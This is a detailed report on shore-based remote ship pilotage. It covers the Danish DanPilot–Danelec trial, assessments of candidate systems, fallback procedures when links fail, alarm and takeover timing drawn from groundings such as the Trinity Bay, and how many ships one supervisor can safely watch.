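In May 2025 the Danish Emergency Management Agency allowed DanPilot and the maritime technology company Danelec to test remote pilotage on about 50 transits over a period of up to 18 months. According to Marine Link, the test was limited to ships with a draught of less than 13 metres in the Kattegat and the western Baltic, on transits where pilotage is not compulsory. The pilots work from a centre in Randers, and Maersk is among the companies providing ships. The partners expected the method to suit at most a tenth of DanPilot's work in Danish waters.

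The data come from the voyage data recorder, which stores readings from a ship's instruments so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. According to IMPA, a Danelec server on board sends the recorder's data by satellite to the company's cloud service, and the pilot's workstation retrieves them from there. The server only sends data, so nobody ashore can use it to steer the ship. The pilot sees the ship's position on an electronic chart, along with its heading, speed, depth, rudder, engine and AIS data.

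The pilot and the crew talk through NCC Communicator, a separate DanPilot program that runs on a tablet on the bridge with its own microphone and loudspeaker. It also carries video, text and drawings, and highlights each written instruction until the crew acknowledge it.

DanPilot vets the crews as well as the ships. The bridge team take an online course and then complete a remote transit while an assessor watches on board. At least one vetted person must be on the bridge every time. The pilots' training includes five transits alongside a colleague, ten on their own with feedback, and four days of instruction in vessel traffic services.

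By April 2026 DanPilot was preparing for a regular service, but the Emergency Management Agency had not yet authorised operational use, according to DanPilot's procurement notice, *Technical Solution for Remote Pilotage Communication and Data Integration* (2026). DanPilot expected approval during 2026 but could not say which customers, ships or waters it would cover. It planned to award the contract to Danelec without a competition because it knew of very few comparable systems.

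If the 18-month test began on time, it ended in November 2026. Neither the results nor a later decision seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the regular service has permission. Fifty transits would be far too few to establish an accident rate, so even good results would mainly show that the link and the procedures work in everyday use.

Trade reports differ on whether the trial uses AI. WorkBoat365's *DanPilot and Danelec to Launch Data-Driven Remote Pilotage* (2025) refers to "AI-enhanced ship guidance systems", but DanPilot mentions no AI in its notice, and IMPA describe none in their detailed account of the system. The confusion may have arisen because Danelec presents itself as a leader in AI-based analysis of ship data. On this evidence, pilots in Randers work from instrument readings, so command centres can learn about remote piloting from the trial but not about supervising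 AI.

### What the R-Pilot assessment found

The R-Pilot team examined the Danish system and a Norwegian one in 2025, looking for equipment to use in trials in compulsory pilotage waters. Pilots' organisations commissioned and wrote its report. Remote pilotage could change or remove their members' jobs, which is a reason to read the ratings carefully. The executive committee of IMPA ordered the study, experienced pilots from six countries oversaw it, and the Canadian Coast Guard and Lloyd's Register, a ship classification society, provided some outside expertise.

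In November 2024 the team publicly invited manufacturers to propose systems. Only three did, and several companies the team had expected to apply decided not to. One of the three, the security company Dryad Global, withdrew because it had only part of a system. The assessors questioned each of the two remaining developers for a day in London. They then took the pilots' own list of tasks and rated the risk of doing each task with each system, from very low to very high. They did not try either system on a ship.

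These ratings made up operational readiness, the first of four criteria. Compatibility meant the system could work on different ships and with their standard equipment. Scalability meant it could serve any compulsory pilotage area and many ships at once, each with its own pilot. Security meant protection against cyberattack.

The Norwegian company AD Navigation built its system for mooring tankers to buoys and floating oil platforms. Three portable sensors on the tanker measure its position and movement very precisely and send the data by radio to a mooring master on another vessel, who must stay within 500 metres. That person can see the tanker and, if necessary, climb aboard. These are some of the ratings for the two systems:

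| Task | AD Navigation | DanPilot and Danelec |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the rudder's position | High risk | Low risk |
| Managing the clearance under the keel | Medium | Low |
| Handling traffic and meetings | Very high | Very high |
| Judging the progress of a turn | High | Very high |
| Managing the pull of passing ships | Medium | Very high |
| Contacting tugs | Very low | Very high |
| Contacting the mooring crew | Very low | Very high |
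| Keeping a data connection, with a backup | Medium | Very high |

The assessors gave the Danish system the worst rating on 20 of the 55 items they rated, and the Norwegian system the worst rating on 7 of 53. The Norwegian system scored well on tugs and mooring because a pilot 500 metres away can use an ordinary VHF radio and watch what happens. But it provides no radar picture or rudder reading and cannot work over the horizon, so the team ruled it out for a shore centre despite its better ratings. IMPA itself warns against comparing the two assessments.

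The Danish system's main weakness is that it has no camera, so the pilot cannot see the view from the ship. The radar pictures come from the voyage recorder, which saves one only every 15 seconds. The pilot cannot adjust the radar to pick out a small boat, or measure distances on it independently. The position comes from the ship's own receiver, with nothing to check it against, so the assessors considered the system unsuitable where jamming of satellite signals is a risk. The system also lacks the precise readings of bow and stern speed that show when a passing ship is pulling the stern sideways. The rate of turn may be missing too, because the rules require a dedicated indicator only on ships of 50,000 gross tonnage or more.

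The developers also had no clear method for a pilot in Randers to talk to tugs or the mooring crew during berthing. The assessors marked both tasks "unachievable". They were concerned that a single fault in the recorder or the server would cut off all the instrument data. If NCC Communicator failed, the pilot would have only a mobile phone or VHF, and would need a coastal radio licence to use VHF from shore.

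The assessors liked NCC Communicator and regarded it as the minimum any remote pilotage system should offer. They still gave the exchange between master and pilot the worst rating, mainly because the backup would be voice only. They also noted that the program stores only text messages, and that the ship's recorder may not capture everything the pilot says. After an accident, these gaps would make it harder to establish who had advised what.

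The Danish system did better on the other criteria. Danelec said its equipment met the relevant cybersecurity standards, and the trial suggested that the system could serve more ships. However, ships with recorders from makers other than Danelec or JRC need extra hardware. The contract in the 2026 notice covers recorders from all the leading manufacturers, which should reduce this obstacle.

Two features of the method probably make the results look worse than they should. The assessors defined "very low" risk as no change to current practice, so a new way of working could not get the best rating even if it were safer. They also rated the Danish system on port work it was not designed for. But they were generous when checking the system against their list of information needs. They counted 12 of the 15 most important items as provided, including position and heading, although the same report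 criticises data delays of 5 to 15 seconds.

The developers could correct the descriptions and comments before publication, but the team did not send them the final ratings. AD Navigation asked only to change the description of its system. DanPilot and Danelec clarified several technical points, described their experience in the trial and stressed that they had designed their system for ships passing through open waters, not for ports. They would also prefer that the study not test it independently on the St Lawrence River in Canada, where pilotage is compulsory. Nothing in the report suggests that they disputed the lack of a camera or live radar, which matters more to a designer than the ratings.

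The team concluded that neither system was ready for its trials, which would have revealed the limits of the equipment rather than those of remote pilotage. "We have had a glimpse of what might be possible," IMPA's president, Simon Pelletier, told the trade publication Riviera. Alain Arseneault, head of the Canadian pilotage centre that co-wrote the report, said developers had shown far less interest than expected. IMPA planned a second invitation with more detailed requirements, including cameras that work by day and night, radar the pilot can control and a link with no single point of failure. A command centre that puts cameras on ships for its AI could use them to meet the first requirement, provided the link can carry live video ashore.

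### What pilots notice when they work from shore

Sharma, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), in *From Ship to Shore*, interviewed six pilots who were training for remote work at a Scandinavian port. The team, which included researchers from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, held the interviews in autumn 2024, and each lasted about an hour. The pilots had 4 to 20 years of experience in the job.

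They described difficulty telling a faulty reading from a mistake of their own. On a bridge, a pilot who doubts the heading can look out of the window. One of the six said he would ask the captain or the officer on watch to confirm the reading before acting. That is sensible, but it takes time and depends on the crew to notice the fault. Another pilot said that on board you feel the wind pick up at once, while ashore it takes a while to understand why the ship is moving differently.

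The same pilot said that if a ship is hard to steer at the start, he suspects the rudder is small and expects trouble in tight manoeuvres later. He thought a shore pilot would struggle to notice this. A centre could perhaps recover some of this information by comparing each rudder order with the turn that follows. Software could do that comparison well, but the researchers did not test the idea.

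The pilots mainly asked to see what the crew see, in real time, including the radar, chart, engine panel and rudder indicator. One also said he was not using his "whole set of skills" and complained that he kept looking at the same number every few seconds, which drew his attention away from other things.

Six people is a very small sample, although they were all the pilots then qualified for remote work at that port. The interviews are good evidence of the problems this group expected or had met, but not of how common those problems would be elsewhere or whether any would cause an accident. Sharma and colleagues carried out the work within a Swedish project that was developing remote pilotage, so the pilots were commenting on an unfinished service.

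That project has tested how pilot and crew should talk to each other. According to its mid-term report, *Halvtidsrapport nautisk riskanalys* (Gripenblad and Johannesson, 2024), the team first chose VHF radio in the port of Oxelösund because it is familiar and very robust. Only one person can speak at a time, which keeps messages short and clear. But VHF did not suit the heavier traffic of Gothenburg, so the team switched to a conference call over the mobile network that stays open throughout the transit. The pilot can then hear everything the crew say to each other, which is probably the best way for someone ashore to judge their mood and competence. Calls sometimes drop, so VHF remains as a backup.

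The Swedish team also gave the lead to the crew, who navigate the ship along an agreed route and announce each action for the pilot to confirm or correct. This puts less strain on the link than a stream of helm orders, and the crew already know what to do if the link fails. It also requires more of the crew. The bridge has two navigators and a lookout, and the master must have a pilotage exemption certificate for a Swedish port or equivalent knowledge, so the ships that qualify are likely to be the ones that need a pilot least.

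The Swedish team also did not find a safe way for a pilot ashore to guide a ship all the way to the quay, despite a great deal of work in the simulator. Gripenblad and Johannesson say that many of the hoped-for savings depend on finding one, because otherwise a pilot still has to board for the last stretch. As an alternative, they suggest letting some masters berth without a pilot, which would require a change in the rules.

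### Norway's experience at Kvitsøy

Norway tried piloting from shore two decades earlier, at the Kvitsøy traffic centre on its west coast. *Landbasert losing av skip gjennom norske farleder* (Turbekkmo, 2023) reports that DNV estimated in 2001 that remote pilotage would prevent 13% of collisions and groundings, against 15% for pilots on board, though the data were uncertain. DNV's conditions included two navigators on the bridge and the same voyage plan on the charts on board and ashore. In 2004, after five pilots had trained in Rotterdam, the coastal authority hoped to set up a permanent service in many places.

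Kvitsøy later gave up remote piloting. The official evaluation, *Pilots as vessel traffic operators* (Jean-Hansen, Sagberg and colleagues, 2005), concluded that it would be safer to staff the centre with ordinary traffic operators than with specially trained pilots, mainly because the work requires efficient communication between the operators and the centre's technical systems. This conclusion probably influenced the decision, but it concerns who should staff a traffic centre and does not show that advice from pilots ashore was unsafe for ships. For a command centre, it suggests that skill on the bridge does not automatically carry over to the control room.

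A government committee advised against shore-based pilotage again in 2013. According to Turbekkmo, the committee doubted that the technology of the time was robust enough, or that it would let a pilot ashore share the crew's understanding of the situation well enough. Satellite links and mobile networks have improved a great deal since then, but the assessors of the Danish system raised much the same doubts in 2025.

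### What to do when the link fails

The existing projects provide parts of a fallback procedure. In the Swedish scheme described by Gripenblad and Johannesson, the pilot and crew exchange phone numbers before the transit, agree on a reserve VHF channel and check that they have loaded the same route. The crew must also be ready to finish the passage through the channel without help. In Denmark the vetted crews hold a lower qualification than a pilotage exemption certificate, and IMPA objects that these crews could not make up for losing the pilot's local knowledge.

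The pilot or crew first has to notice that a link has failed. A frozen display can look the same as one showing a ship on a steady course, so each reading should show its age and disappear after a few seconds without an update. With a one-way data feed, the crew may have no sign that the pilot has stopped receiving data, so the pilot has to tell them immediately. The voice line needs regular check calls, because silence could mean that all is well or that the line is dead.

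A centre might adopt rules like these for the container ship. In them, a "waiting place" is an anchorage or a reach where the ship can safely hold its position. The pilot and master mark the waiting places on the route before they start.

| What fails | What the centre does | What the ship does |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Tells the bridge, switches off any AI function that needs the cameras, and avoids a meeting or a difficult bend until the picture returns | Posts an extra lookout and reports small boats |
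| Instrument data | Follows the ship on shore radar and AIS, and gives advice by voice only as far as the next waiting place | Reads out its heading, speed and rudder angle, and stops at the waiting place |
| Voice | Tries the reserve channel, the phone and text in that order, asks the VTS to pass on messages, and withdraws the AI's advice | Tries the same channels and keeps to the agreed plan; after one minute, treats the pilot as lost |
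| Everything | Asks the VTS to keep other ships clear and sends a boarding pilot | The master takes the ship to the waiting place |

Voice alone is enough for Rotterdam's shore-based pilotage, but only for ships of up to 160 metres on a short approach. A 220-metre ship in a river should therefore use guidance by voice alone only to reach safety. The one-minute limit on lost contact is a compromise. A shorter limit would trigger the fallback every time a call dropped, but with a longer one, a ship at 10 knots would travel another 310 metres without a pilot for each extra minute.

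A pilot boat travelling at 20 knots takes 15 minutes to reach a waiting ship 5 nautical miles away, and the pilot then has to climb aboard and assess the situation. The ship must therefore wait somewhere it will be safe for all of that time. If waves prevent boarding there, a large ship should not start a remote transit.

The centre should send a pilot aboard before the transit begins if the ship has a steering or engine fault, if the crew cannot repeat instructions correctly, or if the backup channel fails its test. During the transit, it should send one as soon as the ship has only one working voice channel left, or if the position readings disagree and the crew cannot use radar or landmarks to tell which is right. A pilot should board for every berthing with tugs until someone shows that pilots can do this work safely from shore.

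These rules cover a single ship losing its link. If the centre loses power or its network connection, every ship it is guiding loses its pilot at the same time, and there may be only one boat and one boarding pilot on call. The centre therefore needs backup power and a second network connection, and should not have more ships under way than there are free waiting places they can reach.

The law also has to allow for the fallback. In compulsory pilotage waters, a ship that loses contact with its only pilot is immediately navigating without one, which IMPA considers illegal and an unacceptable risk. Yet stopping mid-bend could be more dangerous than carrying on to the waiting place. The pilotage authority should decide in advance that the master may legally continue that far.

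## Designing monitoring so that a person can step in in time

A shore pilot can lose track of a ship even when every camera and data link works. If software handles the routine decisions, the pilot mostly watches, and people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the simple tasks and leave a person to take over when the job is hardest. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, describes that person as "out of the loop". *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) applies both ideas to remote operations centres, where an operator may sit idle for a long time before an alarm.

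Pilots' attention drifts when a display hardly changes. They also come to trust the software more, because after it has been right a few hundred times, checking it again feels like wasted effort. When an alert comes, the pilot may have been busy with another ship and first has to work out where this one is and what the software was trying to do.

People are also poor judges of how much they trust a system. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of automated ships. In one of them, 82.5% of cadets and 66.6% of experienced navigators reported only slight trust in their simulator's systems, yet many still trusted compromised ones in their first exercises. A centre therefore learns more about its pilots' trust by watching what they do than by giving them a questionnaire.

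### The alerts before the Trinity Bay grounding

The most detailed evidence of a watcher failing to act comes from a vessel traffic service. In January 2021 the cargo ship Trinity Bay ran aground on Harrington Shoal, inside Australia's Great Barrier Reef. According to the ATSB, the national transport accident investigator, the traffic centre's software gave a grounding alert nine minutes beforehand. The operator acknowledged this alert, as well as one before it and one after, but investigated none of them. The operator learned of the grounding 12 minutes after it happened, when the master telephoned.

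The operator was only two hours into the first shift after four days off, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. But the operator was monitoring 41 ship movements alone, just under the 45 at which the centre could call in a colleague. A software fault also caused 42 false alerts, out of the 80 alerts the operator received that morning. Another ship, the Mount Hope, set off batches of alerts 11 times in 67 minutes.

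The operator also knew that the Trinity Bay often sailed along the edge of its expected route and set off alerts without being in danger. About 50 minutes before the grounding, the operator had looked into two alerts as the ship passed about 330 metres from an underwater rock, and decided that it was safe. Ignoring the later alerts was a mistake, but the operator had good reason to expect that the ship was not in danger.

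The officer on the ship's bridge made a similar mistake. The planned route ran straight over the shoal, but the officer judged the passage safe because the ship was following it. The traffic centre's software detected the danger because it used its own routes and danger areas. A command centre's alerts need to be similarly independent of the AI's route, because alerts that only check whether the ship is following that route will miss dangers on it.

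### How far the ship travels during a takeover

Suppose the 220-metre container ship is moving at 12 knots under supervision by exception, and the software's advice is taking it too close to the bank. At that speed the ship covers about 123 metres in 20 seconds and 370 metres in 60. The times below are assumptions for a pilot already at the workstation.

| Step | Assumed time | Total distance covered by the end |
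|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 10 seconds | 62 metres |
| Understand the situation and decide | 30 seconds | 247 metres |
| Speak to the bridge and hear the order repeated | 15 seconds | 340 metres |
| Wait for the ship to respond | 30 seconds | 525 metres |

The ship travels 525 metres, more than twice its own length, before the order has any effect, and then needs more room to complete the manoeuvre. The alert therefore has to come at least the sum of those two distances before the danger. If every step takes twice as long, the 525 metres becomes 1,050 metres.

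In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, a 2025 study from Gdynia Maritime University, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners how long they need, after an officer calls them, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Their average estimate for an emergency was 2.9 minutes, during which a ship at 12 knots covers nearly 1,100 metres, and the longest was 10 minutes. Masters with more experience did not report shorter times.

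A small group recalled these times from memory, and the times include the walk to the bridge, which a shore pilot does not have to make. But even if the walk took two of the 2.9 minutes, 54 seconds would remain for understanding the situation, nearly twice the 30 seconds assumed above. If the pilot needed 54 seconds, the container ship would travel about 670 metres before the order took effect. A centre should plan for its slower takeovers rather than the average, which would leave many pilots too little time.

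The masters recalled having an average of 8.1 minutes to act in their most stressful calls, but a ship in a river bend may have only one or two. Of the 37 masters who described such a call, 27 said the officer's handover was effective, while only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. A shore pilot who takes over from software gets no briefing from a colleague who has been steering, so the ship's master should be ready to say in one sentence what the ship is doing.

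A Korean accident shows why the timing of alerts matters. In November 2025 the ferry Queen Jenuvia II, with 267 people on board, missed a turn near Mokpo and hit an island. The first officer was reading the news on a phone while the autopilot steered, according to The Maritime Executive's *South Korea Seeks Arrest of Master as Probe into Ferry Grounding Widens* (2025). The traffic controller ashore was watching five ships and concentrating on another ship that had left its lane.

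The ferry should have turned 1,600 metres before the island. But the coast guard said controllers could reliably detect the missed turn only at 700 to 800 metres, according to Asia Economy's *Was the Accident Foreseeable Three Minutes Before, but Detected Only One Minute*. Asia Economy's *Mokpo Coast Guard Expands Investigation into Queen Zenobia 2 Grounding* reports that a simulation for the coast guard found the ferry needed at least 500 metres to avoid the island (the article spells the ship's name differently).

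At 40 km/h, the lower end of the coast guard's estimate, the ferry would have covered about 610 metres while someone noticed an alert, understood it, decided what to do and spoke to the bridge. An alert at the missed turn would have left 990 metres, almost twice the distance needed. An alert at 750 metres would have left only 140 metres, so even an attentive controller would probably have been too late. The 1,600-metre figure is based on statements by the crew, and an error in it could change the margin for the earlier alert but not the problem with the later one. A command centre could detect a missed turn much earlier if it received live rudder and heading data, which would show within seconds that the turn had not begun.

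The ship also has to respond to the new order. In June 2024 the New Zealand ferry Aratere turned towards the shore because its crew had triggered the wrong autopilot turn. They realised this about 30 seconds later, according to Marine Link. The helmsman pressed the takeover button and turned the wheel hard to port, but nothing happened. Two officers then tried the same. Disengaging the autopilot took about a minute, according to a leaked memo cited in The Maritime Executive's *Report NZ Ferry Ran Aground Because Autopilot Was Turned on Too Early*. At 12 knots, that minute would add 370 metres to the calculation.

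A ferry that ran aground had recently received new steering equipment, and the upgrade project had not fully identified what would change for the crew, according to *Ferry grounding reveals risks when safety-critical upgrades overlook operational impacts*, from New Zealand's accident investigators, TAIC. If a centre ever lets software steer, the master and the shore pilot should agree before the transit how the crew will take back the steering, and the crew should try it once in open water.

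### When the alert should sound

An alert can warn of predicted or present danger. Predictions give the pilot time, but they are often wrong, especially on a river. Alerts about present danger are more reliable but may come too late. The Trinity Bay set off both kinds. The potential-grounding alert came nine minutes before the accident, while the last alert, for a sudden loss of speed, came at about the time the ship hit the shoal.

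A centre needs both quiet notices and loud alarms, with different sounds and different demands on the pilot. A quiet notice could prompt the pilot to look at a ship that may be in trouble in five minutes. A loud alarm should sound while there is still room to complete the takeover, so the distance at which it sounds has to increase with the ship's speed and stopping distance.

Designers also have to choose how sensitive each alert is. Suppose, as a made-up example, that ships pass a bend 10,000 times and are in real danger ten of those times.

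| Setting | Dangers detected | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 of 10 | 200 | 4% |
| Strict | 7 of 10 | 20 | 26% |

The sensitive setting misses only one danger, but it is better only if pilots keep responding to its alerts. After 200 false alerts, they may stop responding to some. If they act on half the alerts at this setting, they will deal with four or five dangers, compared with about six if they act on 90% of the alerts at the strict setting. Research that the ATSB cites also found that frequent false alarms reduce overall performance. The best remedy is better detection, which reduces false alerts without missing more dangers.

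When false alerts become unbearable, people turn them off. Managers at the Australian centre allowed operators to mute the sound after reporting the fault, though the visual alerts stayed on. The supplier took seven months to fix the fault. Under the centre's own definitions, a fault this serious made the system "not fit for operational use", but the service continued with one operator on duty.

The Mokpo centre had reportedly turned off alarms because small fishing boats kept triggering them. The controller, who now faces a negligence investigation, said the route-deviation alarm had been off from the beginning, according to Asia Economy's *Grounded Ferry Captain Never Entered Wheelhouse During 1,000 Voyages Through Accident Area*. The fishing boats were under 20 metres long and did not have to follow the lanes, so filtering them out would have reduced unnecessary alarms while still protecting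 the ferry. The coast guard had already worked on this kind of problem in an upgrade that began in Busan, as Park reported in *Coast Guard Cheong Enhances Accuracy of Route Deviation and Speeding Vessel Alerts*.

A command centre should treat a silenced alarm as a breach of its operating limits. Until someone fixes the alarm, the pilot should return to approval mode or the supervisor should add staff. Both measures take more staff time, which gives managers a reason to repair a faulty alarm quickly.

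### What the pilot should see first

A pilot who has just heard an alarm has little time to search through screens. Porathe proposes a "quickly getting into the loop" display, which opens by itself and shows only what the operator needs for this problem. It shows the danger, the weather and visibility, and the automation's planned action, with a countdown to that action. It also lists alternatives that the operator can select with a click.

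In an earlier paper, *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe argues that the system must always have its own plan. The operator may overrule it, but the software should never simply hand over the ship. Porathe compares such a handover with the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors and the automatic system suddenly left the pilots in control. The display is for decisions over the next one to ten minutes, and the automation makes any faster decision.

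How much warning an operator needs depends on what they were doing beforehand. Porathe asks whether it is "six seconds or six minutes". A ship at 12 knots travels 37 metres in six seconds and 2.2 kilometres in six minutes. Under a scheme of "operator readiness levels", each operator would have a maximum response time for each part of the shift, and the ship's software would alert them early enough to allow for it. This is sensible, but setting a maximum response time does not guarantee that the operator will be ready within it.

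The countdown tells the pilot how long is left to object, but it may also push them into accepting a plan they have not understood. Porathe suggests that the automation could begin its preferred manoeuvre before the operator replies. A loaded ship that has started a turn may have no room to undo it, so the early action should leave other options open. Slowing down on a straight reach would usually do this, but it could be the wrong choice if another ship is close behind.

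A more basic weakness, which Porathe acknowledges, is that the display can show the right information only if the software has correctly diagnosed the problem. A pilot may need help most when that diagnosis is wrong, so the display should always include the radar picture and an ordinary chart that the pilot can check independently. The 2021 proposal came from desk research without user tests.

### Showing reasons and uncertainty

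Explanations could help a pilot spot the software's mistakes. If it proposes 6 knots and lists only the current and traffic as its reasons, a pilot who knows that the bend is exposed can see that it left out the wind. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust. This is good for safety, because a pilot who understands a poor proposal should trust it less.

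But more information can also slow the pilot down. The review found that extra layers of explanation do not always improve people's awareness of the situation, and that much of the advice on designing them has never been tested empirically. Most of the designs are concepts or have been tested only in simulators. A centre could start with one line giving the main reason and let the pilot open the rest during quiet periods.

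Uncertainty is harder to show well. One of Porathe's sketches puts a certainty score of 98 beside the automation's chosen course. That number is of little use unless the designers can show that the software is right 98% of the time in similar situations, and it could discourage the pilot from checking. A shaded band around the predicted track would be more useful, because the pilot could see whether the band reaches the bank.

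### Cameras, charts and traffic lights

A camera-first workstation gives the pilot something close to the view from the bridge. It helps the pilot see small boats, berth the ship and judge whether another ship has started to turn. A chart-first workstation makes it easier to see the planned route, the depth and a slow drift towards the bank. It also works at night and uses less bandwidth.

The most ambitious camera-first design is Prometheus, a workstation at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes seven rounds of design, beginning with a single screen in a van. The later version gives the operator a 225-degree panorama, directional sound and controls with physical feedback. In tests with a small research ferry, the workstation reportedly improved awareness and reduced mental effort, but the cluster gives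 no figures and has an interest in promoting the region's technology.

Christensen and colleagues used Prometheus to test handovers. Five people overrode the real ferry while imagining they were captains responsible for ten ferries. The researchers wanted to improve the design, and five people are too few to establish a takeover time for a large ship.

There is little evidence comparing the two approaches. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulator study in which an operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre with a narrow camera view and radar data than with radar data alone. The operator said a full view would have allowed an earlier decision. In a survey in the same review, 11 of 32 people asked for all-round cameras. In other simulations, warnings on the main chart improved responses.

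For a shore pilot guiding a large ship along a river, the chart seems a better main view than the camera, because most of the danger lies under the water or beyond the next bend. An immersive cockpit also suits one ship better than several. An alert should automatically open the camera view in the right direction, and the pilot could switch to a camera-first layout near the berth.

A centre could give each ship a green, amber or red light so that staff can monitor many ships at once. Zhang and colleagues describe a finer scale with five colours, based on how close two ships will come and how soon. Staff can scan such lights quickly, but the lights don't show the reason for the colour, and green only means that the software has found nothing wrong. If a ship's data stop arriving, its light should turn grey.

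Status lights can also hide a pattern of brief alarms. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky registered 18 low-oil alarms, each of which cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm, its generators shut down automatically and the ship drifted close to the shore. A simple light would have returned to green after each alarm, so a summary for a shore pilot should keep a count of recent alerts. The summary's colour should depend on how much time remains for a takeover, because a fast ship 1,000 metres from danger needs attention before a slow one at the same distance.

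### Keeping the pilot involved before an alert

One way to keep the pilot alert is to require a regular response, such as pressing a button every ten minutes. This would reveal that a pilot had fallen asleep or left the desk. But a ship at 12 knots covers 3.7 kilometres between presses, and a pilot can press a button without looking at anything. People can also turn such a system off. When the cargo ship BBC Marmara ran aground off Scotland in 2021, its only watchkeeper was asleep and the bridge watch alarm was disabled, according to MAIB, the British marine accident investigator.

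A check-in works better if the pilot has to know something about the ship to complete it. Before each bend, the shore pilot could tell the master the next course and speed, and the master could repeat them. The pilot would then be up to date just before the bend, where they are most likely to have to take over. This takes time and limits how many ships the pilot can handle, but without it the pilot may not really be supervising the transit.

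Approving the route in advance also makes the pilot think about the passage, if the pilot actually checks it. The Trinity Bay's master spent about 30 hours preparing six new passage plans. While entering the route, the master checked that each turning point was in safe water but did not check the lines between them, one of which crossed the shoal. Nobody else checked the plan. The ATSB concluded that drawing the route on the paper chart would have made the danger obvious.

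A centre's software should therefore take the pilot along the route one leg at a time, showing the depths and likely meetings with other ships, instead of offering a single button to approve everything. If the AI changes the route later, the pilot should have to check only the changed part. Otherwise each small change would require a long review, and the pilot would soon start skipping these reviews.

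### Signs that oversight exists only on paper

A centre can be poorly supervised even though a person accepts every proposal and acknowledges every alert. Its records may contain warning signs of this, although each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign in the records | What may be wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot accepts alerts or proposals within a second or two | The pilot is clicking without reading | Whether the pilot was already watching that ship |
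| Pilots silence more alarms each month | There are too many false alerts | Which ships and settings cause them |
| Interventions come later and closer to danger | Attention has faded, or the alerts come too late | The time from the alert to the pilot's first words to the bridge |
| Pilots almost never refuse a recommendation | Approval has become a formality | How many recommendations an experienced pilot would refuse on review |

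The Trinity Bay log shows why a centre should record more than acknowledgements. When another ship, the Sammy, left its route that morning, the operator acknowledged the alert and radioed to ask its intentions. The Trinity Bay's last three alerts received only acknowledgements. If the centre also records when a pilot opens a ship's display or speaks to its bridge, a supervisor can tell these responses apart. The software could also repeat an acknowledged alert after 30 seconds if the ship is still heading for danger. Repeated alerts would add to the noise on a busy watch, so the software should repeat only the most serious ones.

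A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, because pilots should rarely need to refuse recommendations from good software. Suppose pilots refuse 3 recommendations in 1,000, and experienced colleagues who review the same 1,000 would have refused 30. Even if all three refusals were correct, the pilots missed 27 of the 30 poor recommendations. If the reviewers would have refused only four, the pilots could have missed as few as one. The reviewers should not see the original pilot's answer or what happened to the ship, since either could influence their judgement.

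These records are more useful for finding a bad alarm setting or an overloaded watch than for ranking individual pilots. Ranking would encourage pilots to wait a few seconds before clicking, or to refuse a harmless recommendation now and then, which would improve the figures without improving safety. It could also bring the monitoring software under the EU's rules for high-risk AI. Pilots are more likely to report bad alarm settings and overloaded watches if the figures are not used to judge them.

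## How many ships one person can watch

Adding ships is the easiest way to overload a shore pilot, however well the alerts work. The supervision ratio is the number of ships one person supervises at once. In busy water, this ratio can be much higher than one only with direct advice or delegated steering, where the pilot does not have to act on every instruction.

The number of ships per person is hard to compare across jobs, because "watching" a ship can mean different things. The traffic operator on duty when the Trinity Bay ran aground was monitoring 41 ship movements, but each ship had its own officers navigating it. An engineer who watches the machinery of three ships does not have to look out for fishing boats ahead of them.

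### Experiments with one, three and six ships

The most careful experiment comes from NTNU. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated ships and intervene twice. The first intervention was a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to the person. In the second, a takeover, the person had to detect the event and take control. The researchers varied five conditions at random:

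| Condition | Settings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or trained navigators | Both had useful skills, and neither group did better overall |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | It affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance |
| Number of ships | One or three | Performance was worse with three |
| Time available to act | 60 or 20 seconds | Performance was worse with 20 seconds |
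| Decision support system | Available or not | Performance was worse without it |

Five conditions with two settings each give 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants, so each combination probably had one person. This design is efficient for comparing one ship with three, because about 16 people would have done each, but poor for studying particular combinations. Perhaps only one participant had three ships, 20 seconds and no decision support, the combination a designer would most like to know about. Everyone also did the handover before the takeover, so practice may have helped with the takeover.

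The 20-second setting was severe, since early experiments on highly automated inland vessels, cited by Christensen and colleagues, suggest that a takeover can last longer than that even in simple situations. But it is plausible on a river, where a late alert can easily leave so little time. Although gamers and navigators tied, this is no reason to staff a pilotage centre with gamers, because a pilot's licence certifies knowledge of one stretch of water.

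More ships also make the work feel harder. *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) describes two simulator exercises in which gamers and navigators had a higher workload with three ships than with one. Some display designs were particularly difficult for the gamers. Two of the four researchers worked for the Kongsberg Group, which sells equipment for remote operations centres, so they had no commercial reason to find that three ships were harder. However, a higher workload does not necessarily mean more mistakes, and a bored operator might benefit from a little more work.

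The same research project examined more closely where people direct their attention. In *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023) asked four navigators from a ferry company and four VTS operators to watch a 12-minute recording of three unmanned cargo ships crossing the Oslofjord. The participants knew the area and had worked at sea or in traffic services for an average of 22 years. Because they could not intervene, they said aloud what they would have done.

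Over the whole crossing, five of the six people with usable eye-tracking data looked mostly at the map. When a leisure boat got onto a collision course with one of the ships, they turned to the video from the bridge to confirm what the map showed, and five of the six concentrated on the small area around the two vessels. Less than a minute after the encounter ended, another ship in the recording failed to slow down and hit the dock at 10 knots.

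Høstmark and colleagues suggest that the shift to video may be a sign of attention tunnelling, in which a person concentrates so hard on one problem that they miss others. They measured where people looked, not what they understood, so this remains a possibility. It is worrying for shore pilotage because a pilot should give one ship full attention in an emergency, which leaves nobody watching the others.

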